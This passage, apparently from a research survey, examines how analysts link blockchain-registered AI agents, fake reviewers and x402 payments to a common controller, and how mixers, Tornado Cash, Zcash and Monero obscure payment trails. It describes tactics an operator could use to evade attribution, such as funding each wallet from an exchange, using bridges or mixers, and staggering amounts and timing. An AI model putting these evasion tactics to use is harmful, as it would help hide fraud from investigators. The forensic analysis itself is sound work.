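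On Ethereum, one address had funded nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings of three agents. Seventy per cent of the ratings came from a reviewer who had already rated the same agent. The other 27 were first ratings, so all nine reviewers had rated all three agents. The score was 100 in 88.9% of the ratings. Unrelated customers of an exchange can also share a funding address, but nine of them would be unlikely to produce this pattern by chance.

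One funder on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. They wrote 6,295 of them within 24 hours, and gave a score of 70 in 73.2% of cases. So even if the other 25 flagged reviewers on the chain were innocent, most of its ratings would still come from one group that behaves like a single automated system.

The clearest case on Base involved 80 accounts that one operator had funded through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The entire history of 56 accounts consisted of eight transactions followed by ten consecutive ratings. The first-funder rule would have missed this group because it excludes smart contracts. Xiong and colleagues found it by tracing the funding transactions back to the ordinary account that had started them, which worked for 155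 of 157 reviewers funded by contracts. Excluding smart contracts therefore removed some of the best evidence of common control and still let exchange wallets through.

These cases don't show that the smaller groups are also coordinated. Xiong and colleagues report this behaviour mainly for the largest groups, and two reviewers who share a funder and have given three ratings between them would provide little data to measure.

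They also found that 93.8% of Base reviewers had never made the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. This suggests that few of the ratings came from customers who had paid an agent that way. It doesn't show that the reviewers share a controller, because unrelated people can also leave worthless reviews.

Reviews that cited a payment raise another doubt about the flags. Xiong and colleagues report in an appendix that flagged reviewers gave 92.6% of the Base ratings with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. They conclude that the proofs mean little, since a reviewer can enter anything in that field. However, they traced 669 of the proofs to payments on the ledger, and 668 of those payments went to the payment contract of a single agent marketplace.

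Many flagged reviewers therefore seem to have cited real payments. One operator may have been buying from its own agents to make the reviews look genuine, or citing other people's payments. Or the marketplace may have supplied its customers' first funds, as custodial platforms can, which would make unrelated customers appear to share a controller. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

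### Agents registered in bulk

The identity registry provides more direct evidence because it records which account registered each agent and which account holds it now. On Ethereum, 446 transactions each registered more than one agent. These batches made up only 2.6% of registration transactions but registered 15,607 agents, 48.3% of the total. The largest registered 182 agents. Batches registered 7.8% of the agents on Base and only 22 agents on BNB Smart Chain.

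Ownership is similarly concentrated. The top 1% of owning accounts hold 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, compared with 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. When the registry lists the same owner account for two agents, the link between them doesn't have to be inferred. This is the strongest evidence of shared ownership available on a blockchain, but it doesn't show who runs the agents.

Some of the largest holders are platforms that register agents for other people. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 agents in one shared contract, each linked to a separate service. Xiong and colleagues looked at the 50 largest recipients on each chain and tied 9,726 agents, or 5.6% of all registrations, to seven such platforms. They warn that a platform can register an agent without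 operating it. Bulk registration alone therefore doesn't prove that one party controls the agents.

Low ownership concentration can also be misleading. There are 49,187 agents with the same description apart from their names, and almost all of them are on BNB Smart Chain, the chain that looks like it has the most independent owners. One operator may have used a separate account for each agent, or thousands of people may have kept the default text of a popular tool. Ownership records can't show which happened, because an operator who wants to appear to be many people will register each agent from a different account.

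### Funding a fleet separately

The simplest way for an operator to evade first-funder analysis is to buy ether at an exchange and withdraw it directly to each agent's account, which costs only one withdrawal fee per agent. The ledger then shows the exchange as the first funder of all 200 agents. A method that removes exchanges will discard the agents, and a method that keeps exchanges will put them in the same tree as the exchange's other customers.

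Bridges can similarly hide the source of funds. Akshay SP and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when an operator funds accounts from another chain or through a bridge they excluded, and they consider this the most important gap to close. Services that swap one currency for another can also hide the source. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) describes a payout from one such service, Changelly, that came from an address tagged as belonging to the exchange HitBTC. Clustering by that tag would have merged the two businesses. Mixers, which pool many users' funds, are another possible source of funds.

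The operator would still have to keep the agents from behaving alike afterwards. Withdrawing the same amount 200 times in one hour would stand out, and so would having all 200 agents rate the same ten sellers. Varying the amounts and spreading the withdrawals over several weeks would help, but would cause some delay. The agents would also have to avoid sending money to each other or cashing out through the same deposit address.

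The exchange can still see that one customer withdrew funds to the fleet's 200 addresses. If it has verified that customer's identity, its records are better evidence than anything on the public ledger. But an outside analyst can't see those records, and police would first need a reason to ask that particular exchange.

Cheap transactions help the operator as well. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of submitting a rating at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. At those prices, one rating from each of 200 accounts would cost $11 on Ethereum and 54 cents on Base, plus the cost of funding the accounts. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each funder or cluster. This would restrain operators who fund everything from one address, but all the customers of a large exchange would also share one limit unless the registry exempted exchanges.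 If it did, careful operators would fund their agents from exchanges.

### Limiting what extra identities can gain

Some designers avoid the detection problem by making extra identities less useful. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), the amount a seller can receive depends on how much trust, measured in money, other agents have extended to it. A payment goes through only if paths of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees it and adds direct trust between the two, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

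Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a dishonest operator's agents. The operator can create 10,000 more agents and have them all vouch for each other, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through that $20 of trust, so honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk at once. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 synthetic Sybil identities, and the exposure stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost about 4 to 21 cents.

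New sellers have no trust, but they can buy some from designated honest agents, called trust roots, for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive. An operator can still register 200 sellers cheaply, but buying $5 of starting trust for each would cost $1,000. That trust would let the operator take at most $1,000 from buyers, so fraud would not be profitable unless the sellers first earned more trust through sales that satisfied real buyers.

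Bad feedback from dishonest buyers can also use up trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this loss by capping the length of each path. With a cap of four links, each dollar that the operator's agents pay to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of that trust.

The guarantee depends on honest trust roots, so someone has to choose them well. It also covers only the money that buyers might lose. Limits on sales won't stop the 200 agents from posting propaganda or manipulating a market, and AgentValve doesn't try to find out who controls them.

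## Payments made by agents through x402

Agents leave public records when they spend money as well as when they receive it, so an analyst might try to link the fleet's agents through their x402 purchases. This is difficult because honest agents, and the companies that fund them, produce most of the patterns that analysts treat as signs of a Sybil operator in other settings.

### One payment, step by step

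Suppose an agent wants to buy a list of product prices from a data service for one cent. The steps below follow *How it works*, a guide from Coinbase, which developed x402 with Cloudflare.

1. The agent requests the list.
2. The service answers with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price quote.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
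4. The service sends the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks it and reports back.
5. The service prepares the list.
6. The service asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
7. Once the facilitator confirms the settlement, the service sends the list to the agent.

According to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, the quote gives the amount, currency, network and recipient address. The currency is usually USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The agent's signature normally permits one transfer of exactly the quoted amount. Cloudflare notes that the facilitator only checks and submits what the agent has signed, and never holds the funds.

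Three addresses appear in the resulting record:

| Address | Where it appears | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Signer of the authorisation and source of the USDC | The wallet the agent spends from |
| Seller | Destination of the USDC | The service that sold the list |
| Facilitator | Sender of the transaction | The company that submitted the payment and paid the fee |

A facilitator submits x402 payments on Base, so the account that sends the transaction is not the one that pays, unlike in an ordinary transfer. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, from September 2025 to June 2026. The money came from 491,587 payer addresses, but only 129 addresses, run by 30 facilitators, submitted the transactions. An analyst who mistook the senders for the payers would attribute all the payments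 to those 129 addresses.

Because the facilitator pays the transaction fees, an agent that only makes x402 payments needs no ether, so there may be no first payment of ether for first-funder analysis to find. The analyst has to trace the agent's first stablecoins instead.

Facilitators' own addresses can be linked by their funding. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, examined 20 addresses that were submitting nine in ten of these payments on Base. It found that one wallet had funded all 20 in nearly identical instalments. This is good evidence that one party runs them, but it doesn't show who controls the agents whose payments they submit. Bitquery also found that almost every other apparent funder was fake. Scammers had sent the addresses counterfeit stablecoins from accounts with lookalike addresses, so a careless trace would have led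 to the wrong party.

Even identifying x402 payments takes some guesswork, because the request and the quote never reach the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues point out that the settlement looks the same as any other USDC transfer that one party authorises by signature and another submits. Ling and colleagues counted only the transfers that a known facilitator had submitted, which totalled $44.1 million, whereas all such transfers totalled $772 million. Bitquery counted all such transfers on five chains and got $2.6 billion for August 2026, but about nine tenths of that had gone through a single bridge contract unrelated to agents.

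The seller may hold a more useful record than the blockchain does. Coinbase tells sellers that they don't need to manage customers' identities, so there may be no customer account for an investigator to ask about. But the agent's second request carries the signed authorisation and comes from an IP address, so a seller that keeps logs can connect the payer's blockchain address to that IP address and to what the agent asked for. The facilitator usually can't, because it deals with the seller's server and not with the agent.

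### Why the usual signs of a bot don't work

Investigators of fake trading look for accounts that are active around the clock, trade at regular intervals and repeat the same small amounts. Ling and colleagues argue that these signs are of little use for x402 payments, because the honest customers are bots too. An agent that checks a price every minute, at a tenth of a cent per check, will legitimately make 1,440 identical payments a day. Many older methods also look for suspicious prices or order patterns, which x402 payments lack because they are plain transfers.

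Suspicious accounts were also less likely to be disposable than x402 payers overall. On Base, 73% of all x402 payers were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of the payers that Ling and colleagues had tied to fictitious or internal payments.

Time of day is somewhat more informative. Ling and colleagues measured how unevenly each payer's activity was spread over 24 hours, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services, 0.12 for payers in linked clusters and 0.08 for payers making fictitious payments. In a randomly chosen pair of one advertised service's payer and one fictitious payer, the former has the higher value 85% of the time. However, the measure mainly separates payers that follow somebody's working day from payers that run around the clock, so an agent that does useful work day and night would look like a fictitious payer.

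Shared funding is a poor sign of fraud because companies have good reasons to fund many agents from one place. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* advises businesses to give each agent its own wallet, keep the balance small and top it up on a schedule, which limits the loss if someone takes over an agent. A company that follows this advice will have many wallets with one funder, receiving similar sums at regular intervals. Investigators of token giveaways look for this same pattern. An analyst who suspected fraud here would be wrong, even though the wallets do have a common controller.

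The analyst could also be wrong about the controller when a custodial platform tops up all its customers' agents from one treasury. If a treasury sends $50 to each of 300 wallets, the blockchain shows the same 300 transfers whether the wallets are the platform's own programs, one customer's fleet, or the agents of 300 strangers. Analysts may miss a new platform for agents because it isn't on their lists of exchanges and is too small to exceed a limit on family size.

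### Does the money ever leave?

Ling and colleagues test whether the money reaches anyone outside the group that spent it. The x402 protocol does not send the money a seller receives back to the wallet that funded its customers, so if the money returns there, someone has chosen to send it in a separate transfer.

The analysis starts with a graph of three kinds of transfer: payments from agents to sellers, funding that agents' wallets receive, and "sweeps", in which a seller moves the money it has received elsewhere. It then groups addresses into clusters by two rules. The first links wallets with the same funder, but only if that funder sends money almost exclusively to one seller and the wallets that pay it. This excludes exchanges and bridges, whose customers pay many different sellers. The second links batches of addresses with the same unusual ending. Two random addresses have about a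 1 in 16.8 million chance of sharing their last six characters, so a shared ending suggests that someone kept generating keys until they got the addresses they wanted.

Each payment then goes into one of three classes:

- **Fictitious:** the payer and the seller are the same address, or they belong to a cluster that no money ever leaves.
- **Internal:** the payer and the seller belong to the same cluster, but some money does leave it.
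- **Unattributed:** the seller is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer isn't in any known cluster.

Suppose a treasury gives ten wallets $50 each, and all ten spend it at one shop that sells to nobody else. If the shop sends the whole $500 back to the treasury, the payments are fictitious. If the shop sends back $499.99 and pays the remaining cent to an unrelated party, the payments are internal. If the ten wallets buy from an unrelated data service instead, the payments are unattributed.

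On Base, the results were:

| Class | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. Their first funds came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so a rule based on shared funders could not soundly link them. But all three stopped within two seconds of each other, which is better evidence of a common controller than their funding, unless a technical failure cut them off.

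It takes 112 paying addresses to account for half of all x402 payments on Base, but only three clusters once the wallets are grouped. Two of the clusters, lnpay and t54, are named after the web domains under which their receiving addresses appear in a public catalogue of x402 services. The third is the November self-payment campaign.

### The lnpay cluster

The lnpay cluster made 23% of all the payments. Ling and colleagues traced its money as follows:

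1. A funder put in 10,000 USDC.
2. It seeded 337 wallets with either 40 or 50 USDC each.
3. The wallets made 31,551,433 payments to one receiving address, or hub, and none to an outside seller.
4. The hub took in $415,765 from these payments, an average of 1.3 cents each.
5. The hub sent $408,848, or 98.34% of what it had received, back to the funder.

The hub's income was about 42 times the funder's 10,000 USDC, so the same money was probably circulating repeatedly. The wallets also received $1.26 million through x402, all but $314 of it from other wallets in the group. The remaining $6,917 of the hub's income left the cluster, which is why these payments count as internal and not fictitious.

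A plausible motive for sending money in circles is to inflate activity, since public indices rank x402 services by number of payments and some tokens are marketed on the volume of activity. Circular payments cost the payer almost nothing when the facilitator covers the fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $143,000 by one estimate and $356,000 by another. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and daily volume fell by about 684,000. This suggests that many payments were worth making only while they were free, although some of the big clusters were winding down that month anyway.

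However, Ling and colleagues don't conclude that one party controls the cluster, that the cluster does no real business or that anyone meant to deceive. They can't see whether each payer received a service in return. They compare internal payments to entries in a payment company's own books. Such entries may reflect real sales, but they don't show that many independent customers have adopted the system.

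This caution matters particularly for lnpay because Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's own product page, titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", when they explain that wallet providers legitimately fund many agents from one treasury. AIsa describes its business as model access, the clearing of small payments and automated treasury services for agents. A platform like that might fill its customers' wallets, collect the money as they used its models, and return it to the treasury to fill the wallets again. The customers could pay their bills by card, which the blockchain wouldn't show. In that case, the 337 wallets might belong to 337 unrelated parties, to one company, or to any number of owners in between. No analysis of the transfers will settle how many owners there are, though the platform's customer list probably would.

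The study loosely calls the clusters "operators", and one summary describes 84.98% of the payments as operators settling among their own addresses. The evidence shows that the addresses in each cluster have linked funding, so when the study reduces 112 payers to three, those three are better read as funding groups than as the people or companies in charge.

Ling and colleagues also checked how much of their estimate depends on shared funding alone. The three largest internal clusters each have at least one other sign of common control. In lnpay, money returned to the funder; in t54, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day; and in ainalyst, the hub was repaid 16 seconds after it funded a payer. Leaving out every internal cluster without a second sign lowers the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 85% to 72%. The shared date in t54 is weaker evidence than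 some of the other signs, because a custodial platform that activated all its customers on launch day would also have many first payments on one date.

### What the test misses

The test can expose a fleet that buys from its own shop, but most fleets have no reason to do that. Suppose the fifty browsing agents get their USDC from one treasury and spend it on data from unrelated companies. Their money leaves the cluster with every purchase, so the test leaves the payments unattributed, as it would for honest, independent buyers. The shared treasury may still be a clue to their controller, but where the money goes afterward doesn't strengthen that clue.

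An operator who runs a fake shop can also stay out of the internal class by funding each wallet separately from an exchange, the same tactic that evades first-funder analysis. The unattributed class is therefore an unknown mixture. Only $187,861 of its $12.8 million went to services in the public catalogue. The rest went to addresses that might be private services, ordinary wallets or more of the operators' own accounts. Ling and colleagues had seven people label 500 payers from summaries of their behaviour, then trained models on the 438 clear cases. The models classed 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This result adds little, because if the labellers mistook machine-like payers for fakes, the models would learn the same mistake. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the result out of their main figures.

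### How many of the payers are AI agents?

A payment to an independent seller might still come from an ordinary script. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to estimate how much x402 spending comes from AI agents. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing services and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 transactions on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge then removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million that was likely commerce.

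Two tests gave an upper and a lower figure for the agents' share. The permissive test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount, which gave a share of 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either had paid more than one seller or appeared in an ERC-8004 registry. This gave a share of 0.6%, or about $154,000.

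These figures depend heavily on the assumption that an agent pays varying prices while a script repeats the same one. Hodge admits that an agent with a single purpose may call one service at one price for months, in which case both tests would miss it. A script can also vary its prices. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had made 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices, all to one address that had spent almost nothing. Hodge's screen for bulk flows should catch that wallet, but the price test would not. The true share could therefore be outside the range of 0.6% to 7.5% that the two definitions produce.

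The screens also count addresses, not controllers. The lnpay hub had 337 paying wallets, none of which was the hub itself, so by Hodge's description its income would pass all three screens as likely commerce. Grouping the wallets by controller before screening would have removed that income. The sum is small, at $415,765, but other clusters could pass the same way.

Hodge gives three reasons why it is hard to say who is responsible for an agent's payment:

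- Owners can declare their agents in a public registry, but nobody verifies the claims and most don't make one.
- The agent signs and the facilitator submits, with no person approving the payment in between.
- The payments are too small to trigger most limits on value and so numerous that they exceed most limits on count, so controls designed for people work badly.

The lack of verified ownership is the most serious of these for tracing. A human approval would create a useful record, and some businesses keep one. Fireblocks, for example, lets its customers require a person's approval above a chosen amount. But the fleet's operator has no reason to require approval for one-cent purchases. The problem with limits affects monitoring more than attribution, since an investigator who already has a suspect address can read all its payments, however small. TRM would profit if companies bought new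 monitoring for agents, as Hodge recommends, although the low estimate of agentic spending does not make that market look large.

### What cards and other payment systems record

Much of what agents buy will never go through x402. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says existing cards suit purchases for a person, such as a flight, but not tiny payments between programs, where a card's fixed fee would exceed the price. The fleet's shopping agents might pay shops by card and use x402 to buy the data they need.

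According to *SoK*, a survey of agent payment systems by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), Mastercard Agent Pay gives an agent a token that stands in for the card details, and the card network authorises each purchase separately. If fifty agents used fifty tokens for one card, the issuer could presumably link them immediately, while shops might take them for fifty different customers.

Other systems record identity or consent. The same survey describes Skyfire, which ties agents to verified credentials, and Kite, which ties each payment to a user, an agent and a session. Google's AP2 is a framework for checking that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Such records could directly show who controls an agent, but only if its operator chooses a system that keeps them. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, can settle payments on a blockchain or in ordinary money, so the available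 evidence depends on the settlement method.

Even x402 payments don't always appear individually on the blockchain. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets a buyer deposit money once and then sign many small payments that stay off the blockchain. According to Circle's *Batched settlement*, the system adds up these payments and records only the net changes in balances on the blockchain. An outside analyst can see the deposit but not which seller received each payment. Without those links, the analyst can't use public data alone to test whether these payments leave a cluster.

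The company that provides an agent's wallet may have information that the ledger doesn't show. Coinbase ties its agent wallet to an email address, and its *Introducing Agentic Wallets* mentions authentication and usage data that pass through its developer platform. Coinbase could easily find an operator who opened all 200 wallets with one email address. If the operator used 200 email addresses, Coinbase would have to link the wallets by other means, such as how and when their owner logs in.

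## Mixers, privacy coins and other breaks in the payment trail

An analyst who follows money from address to address needs the ledger to show where each payment came from. Some services and currencies remove that information, and others move the money to a different ledger. Each breaks a particular assumption that linking methods rely on:

| Technique | Assumption it breaks | Possible sources of a payment, in principle |
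|---|---|---|
| Custodial mixer | The address that funds an account leads back to its owner | Any customer of the mixer |
| CoinJoin | Addresses that sign one transaction have one owner | Any participant in the joint transaction |
| Tornado Cash | A new account's first funder leads back to its owner | Any earlier depositor in the same pool |
| Zcash, when shielded | Sender, recipient and amount are public | Any earlier deposit into the shielded pool |
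| Monero | A payment shows which coin it spends | Any of the 16 coins that the payment names |
| Bridge | The trail stays on one blockchain | Usually one, because the bridge must record whom to pay |

### How 1,000 deposits shrink to three

The anonymity set of a withdrawal is the group of deposits that could have paid for it. Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, distinguish between the nominal set, which contains every earlier deposit, and the much smaller set that remains plausible once an analyst considers how people behave. They measure anonymity in bits. If the analyst gives deposit i a probability pᵢ of being the source, the anonymity of the withdrawal is

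A = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When n deposits are equally likely, this equals log₂ n, so losing one bit halves the number of candidates.

Suppose a pool accepts deposits of exactly 1 ether and has received 1,000 of them, each from a different address. Someone then withdraws 1 ether to a new address. An analyst could narrow down the source like this:

| Clue | What the analyst does | Deposits left | Bits, if equally likely |
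|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts every earlier deposit | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Address reuse | Drops 150 deposits whose owners withdrew to the address they had deposited from | 850 | 9.73 |
| Timing | Keeps deposits from the previous 24 hours | 40 | 5.32 |
| Amounts | Sees that the new address also made two withdrawals from a 10-ether pool, and keeps depositors who paid into that pool exactly twice | 3 | 1.58 |

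Each of the three remaining deposits has less than a one-in-three chance of being the source, because any of the rules may have thrown out the right deposit. If the rules are independent and keep the right deposit 95%, 60% and 80% of the time, all three rules keep it only 46% of the time, so each candidate has about a 15% chance. Spreading the other 54% evenly over the 997 rejected deposits gives 7.1 bits of anonymity, the same as 141 equally likely deposits. The three candidates are good leads, but merging any of them with the new address would probably create a false merge.

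### Custodial mixers and CoinJoin

A custodial mixer takes customers' coins and later pays them back with different ones. Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain is Watching You*, point out that customers have to trust the operator, who can keep the money, as some have. The operator can also record which payout belongs to which deposit. A customer may therefore be hidden from the public but not from the operator, or from police who seize the records.

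Investigators can also go after a mixer's operator. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable. Identifying a mixer's operator is a separate problem from matching its customers' deposits to their payouts.

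A CoinJoin needs no custodian. Suppose five strangers build one Bitcoin transaction in which each receives exactly 0.1 bitcoin at a new address. All five sign, so the multi-input heuristic wrongly merges their clusters. Each 0.1 output could belong to any of the five, which gives 2.3 bits of anonymity. The change outputs are easier to match to their owners. If one participant contributed a coin of 0.37 bitcoin and no one else's was close to that size, the output of slightly under 0.27 is almost certainly that participant's change.

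The equal outputs also make a CoinJoin easy to recognise, so an analyst can leave it out of the clustering. This loses a possible link but avoids a false merge. Kappos and colleagues' classifier can also detect most of the clusters that CoinJoins have already corrupted, so analysts can avoid most of the harm to clustering. Neither step reveals who received which output.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pool deposits without a custodian. Each pool accepts one size of deposit, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, so that amounts reveal as little as possible. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, explain how it works:

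1. The user's software generates a random secret and computes a hash of it.
2. The user deposits 1 ether along with the hash, which the contract adds to its record of deposits.
3. Later, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the recorded hashes, without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to whatever address the user has chosen.

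A new address has no ether to pay the transaction fee for withdrawing from a mixer, and sending it ether from an old address would link the two. An intermediary called a relayer can submit the withdrawal instead and deduct a fee from the amount withdrawn. The new address then receives its first funds from the mixer's pool, so tracing where those funds came from doesn't help find the owner.

These studies relied on users' carelessness rather than on breaking the cryptography. Béres and colleagues searched for people who deposited and withdrew with the same address, set the same unusual transaction fee both times, or sent money directly between their deposit and withdrawal addresses. By April 2020, these clues linked 17.1% of withdrawals from the 0.1-ether pool to deposits, compared with 5.3% from the 100-ether pool.

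They also found that many users whose deposits and withdrawals they could link had withdrawn less than a day after depositing. When they assumed that each withdrawal came from a deposit at most a day old, the average anonymity set in the smallest pool fell from 400 to about 12. However, they tested this on withdrawals already known to fit the assumption. If a user waited longer than a day, the assumption would exclude the right deposit.

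*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2022) used five rules to remove depositors who had probably already withdrawn their money. This reduced the average anonymity set by 27.34% in Tornado Cash's four ether pools and by 46.02% in a similar mixer on BNB Smart Chain. But about 4,600 of the 6,433 depositing addresses in the 100-ether pool remained candidates.

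Their most productive rule linked a depositing address to a withdrawing address if money had ever passed directly between them. They checked it against pairs of addresses that seemed to share an owner, based on how people had collected token giveaways. The rule linked all 229 of these pairs but also 384 others, for a precision of 37%. Some of the 384 may be real links that the giveaway data missed. However, the perfect recall overstates how well the rule works, because both the rule and the giveaway data depend on transfers between addresses. People also pay strangers, so a direct transfer is weak evidence of a shared owner.

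The rules can help when an investigator already has a suspect. Wang and colleagues traced money stolen from the exchange Upbit in 2019 to an address that deposited 1,524 ether across three pools. Another address withdrew the same total over roughly the same period, then sent 1,520 ether to an address that cashed out at the exchange Huobi. If the match is right, Huobi's customer records could identify the person who cashed out.

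Cristodaro and colleagues extended the measurements to August 2024 and to three blockchains. Address reuse and direct transfers linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals, depending on the chain. Matching each remaining deposit to the next withdrawal raised the total to 34.7% on Ethereum and Polygon, and to 21.1% on BNB Smart Chain. They trust this timing rule less than the other two. It would also match two strangers who used a pool one after the other, so 5.1% to 12.6% is the safer estimate.

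Criminals with a lot to lose are more careful. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compiles 27 thefts whose proceeds went through Tornado Cash or a newer mixer, Railgun. Checking for address reuse exposed only 1.48% of the thieves' addresses, and checking for direct transfers exposed only 1.27%. No rule of this kind worked in more than four cases.

Xing, Jin and colleagues (2026) had somewhat more success in *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum*. They first mapped the addresses that thieves had used before the mixer, then looked for withdrawals that later had contact with those addresses or that matched the earlier deposits across several pools. This produced candidates in 7 of the 18 cases that involved Tornado Cash. Public reports supported 222 of 442 candidates in one case and 47 of 82 in another. The other candidates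 may be right or wrong, so if the public reports are correct, precision was at least 50% in the first case and 57% in the second.

### Zcash and Railgun, where amounts can give users away

The cryptocurrency Zcash has two kinds of address. Transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's, while shielded addresses use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the sender, recipient and amount. Payments between the two kinds still show the transparent address and the amount.

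In *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018), Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues showed that a few identifiable parties produced much of the shielded pool's traffic. Zcash's rules required newly created coins to enter the shielded pool before anyone could spend them, so mining companies made many deposits. The researchers identified 14 mining pools that had made 108,842 deposits, 60% of them from Flypool. An analyst tracing an ordinary person's withdrawal could set most of these aside.

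Wang and colleagues note that miners and Zcash's founders accounted for 65.6% of the value withdrawn in the 2018 study, so it shows less about ordinary users. The founders' share of new coins ended in November 2020, which removed one source of recognisable payments. The study's figures shouldn't be read as the odds of tracing a Zcash payment now.

Railgun offers a similar shielded pool on Ethereum. Its users can deposit any amount of many different tokens, pay each other inside the pool, and withdraw to a public address. This is more flexible than Tornado Cash, but the amounts can link withdrawals to deposits. If someone deposits 4.6317 ether and three later withdrawals of 1.2, 2.4317 and 1 ether add up to exactly that amount, the withdrawals may have come from that deposit. As the pool grows, more combinations will add up by chance.

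Huseynov and colleagues combined clues from amounts, timing, address reuse and earlier public transactions, and linked 17.65% of Railgun withdrawals to a single deposit. Searching for matching sums reduced the anonymity of the median withdrawal by 3.42 bits, which is like cutting the number of equally likely candidates by a factor of about 11. The links are probabilistic, and 17.65% is the share of withdrawals for which the rules gave one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

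Béres and colleagues describe how an analyst could also mark someone's balance by sending a tiny payment that changes its last digits, then watch for those digits when money leaves a shielded pool. They estimated that such a mark would survive in 21.83% of addresses with no more than 50 transactions, but in only 0.073% of all addresses, including very active ones. Marking an agent that pays for services all day would therefore rarely work.

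### Monero

Monero hides every payment by default. A payer names a group of existing coins, called a ring, and signs in a way that proves ownership of one without revealing which. Since 2023 or earlier, each ring has had 16 members, 15 of them decoys. Monero also hides amounts and sends each payment to a new one-time address, so an analyst has no reused addresses to cluster.

Early versions of Monero were much weaker. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser, Soska and colleagues, 2017) found that 64% of all inputs had no decoys. Those inputs also weakened other users' privacy. If a ring contains coins A, B and C, and the ledger shows that A and B were spent elsewhere without decoys, then C must be the real coin. Repeating this process of elimination revealed the real coin in 63% of the inputs that did have decoys.

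A coin's age was another clue to whether it was the one being spent. People tend to spend coins soon after receiving them, but Monero's software chose decoys that were typically older. In cases where elimination had revealed the real coin, it was the newest in the ring 92% of the time. Möser and colleagues estimated that guessing the newest coin would be right about 80% of the time overall.

Monero's developers fixed much of this. In March 2016 they began requiring at least two decoys, and in September 2017 they raised the minimum to four. They also introduced hidden amounts in January 2017 and made the decoys' ages more realistic. The share of inputs whose real coin could be found by elimination fell from 95% in March 2016 to 20% in January 2017. In *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (2018), Hinteregger and Haslhofer could identify only 5.22% of ring members in recent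 transactions as real or decoy. Even that required comparing Monero with two copies of its blockchain on which some people had spent the same coins again.

A software bug then exposed some payments again. Hammad and Victor (2024), in *Monero Traceability Heuristics*, describe an error that stopped a widely used wallet library from choosing decoys exactly ten blocks old. A coin can first be spent ten blocks, or about 20 minutes, after it is received. So if a ring had exactly one member of that age, that member was almost certainly the real coin. On a test network where the real coins were known, this rule was correct in all but two of 92,954 cases.

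On the real network, the rule identified about 1.37 million spent coins. The bug went unnoticed for almost four years before the developers fixed it in April 2023, and old payments remain exposed on the ledger. The rule never worked on coins whose owners waited longer before spending them. Hammad and Victor, like Hodge, work for TRM Labs, but the test network makes this result easier to trust than most vendor claims.

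### Moving between blockchains

A bridge takes a deposit on one blockchain, locks or destroys the tokens, and releases equivalent tokens on another. It usually doesn't hide the link between the two transactions, because the computers that release the tokens need the recipient's address, and the bridge normally publishes it. The difficulty for an analyst is noticing that a payment went into a bridge, then finding and reading the matching record on the other chain.

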